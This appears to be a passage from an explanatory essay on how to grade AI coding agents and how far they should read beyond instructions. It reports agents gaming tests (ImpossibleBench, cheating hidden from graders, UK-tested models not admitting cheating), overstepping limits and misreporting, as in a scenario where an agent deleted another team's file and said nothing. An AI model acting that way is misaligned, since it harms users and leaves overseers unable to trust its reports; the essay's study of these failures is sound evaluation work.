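Missed cheating can distort comparisons between agents. Suppose one agent cheats in 10% of runs and the grader catches 90% of them, while another cheats in 20% and the grader catches 45%. Both appear to cheat in 9% of runs, so an agent that hides its cheating better can look as honest as one that cheats half as often.

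One safeguard is to check the grader's judgments against people's. Before choosing a grader for SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues compared several models and prompt wordings against labels from human experts. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, built a tool that uses AI to search records of past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This review removes false alarms, but the tool may still miss some cases, as CAISI's parent agency, NIST, acknowledges.

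### How far an agent should go beyond the words

Developers have written rules for interpreting instructions. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" allows for cases like the shop, where the wording of the instructions conflicts with the owner's interests.

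Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should think and act, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should point out a second bug it notices while fixing the first, but needn't fix it. If it can't find a proper solution that makes the tests pass, it should say so rather than write code that merely satisfies them. Nearly every passing solution in ImpossibleBench broke that last rule.

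Liu and colleagues go further and call instructions evidence rather than objectives. This works well for finding out what a task requires, and the partial condition did much better than the literal one. But instructions also give permission and set limits. If the owner says to leave a file alone, an agent shouldn't treat this as one piece of evidence that stronger evidence can outweigh. TiGanEval's success rate is a poor measure of this risk because it doesn't penalize unwanted changes that leave the five requirements intact.

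Agents do sometimes act against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which they clearly did. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. The list covers only known cases, so it can't show how common they are.

An agent can go too far while appearing to follow its instruction. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent both failed to infer an unstated need and overstepped, but a grader that measured only free space would have passed it.

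Whether an agent should act on a guess or ask first depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that the guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $A$ the cost of asking. If the user knows the answer, guessing is better only when

$$(1-q)\,L<A$$

Suppose answering a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess takes four minutes to undo, the agent should guess when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong guess takes an hour to undo, the agent needs to be about 97% sure. Deleting another team's file might be impossible to undo, so almost no degree of confidence would justify doing it without asking.

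In the shop, reading the payment logs takes almost no effort. Checking whether a payment went through before trying again is a small, easily reversed change inside the module the owner asked for. The agent should make this change and explain why. If it also finds customers the shop has already charged twice, it should tell the owner and not send refunds on its own. The refunds may well be right, but nobody has authorized the agent to move that money.

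A single pass or fail result doesn't distinguish these cases. A grader needs a record of the exact instruction and what the agent had permission to change. The record should also show what the agent read and ran, in order, because two agents may write the same payment check when only one has looked at the logs. The other may have copied a common pattern that happened to be right. The record should include every change, even outside the files in question, along with the agent's questions, the answers and its final report to the user.

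The grader can then judge separately whether the agent did what the instruction stated, met the unstated requirements, made unauthorised changes, and reported its work honestly. The grader can't rely on the agent's own account for these judgments. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.
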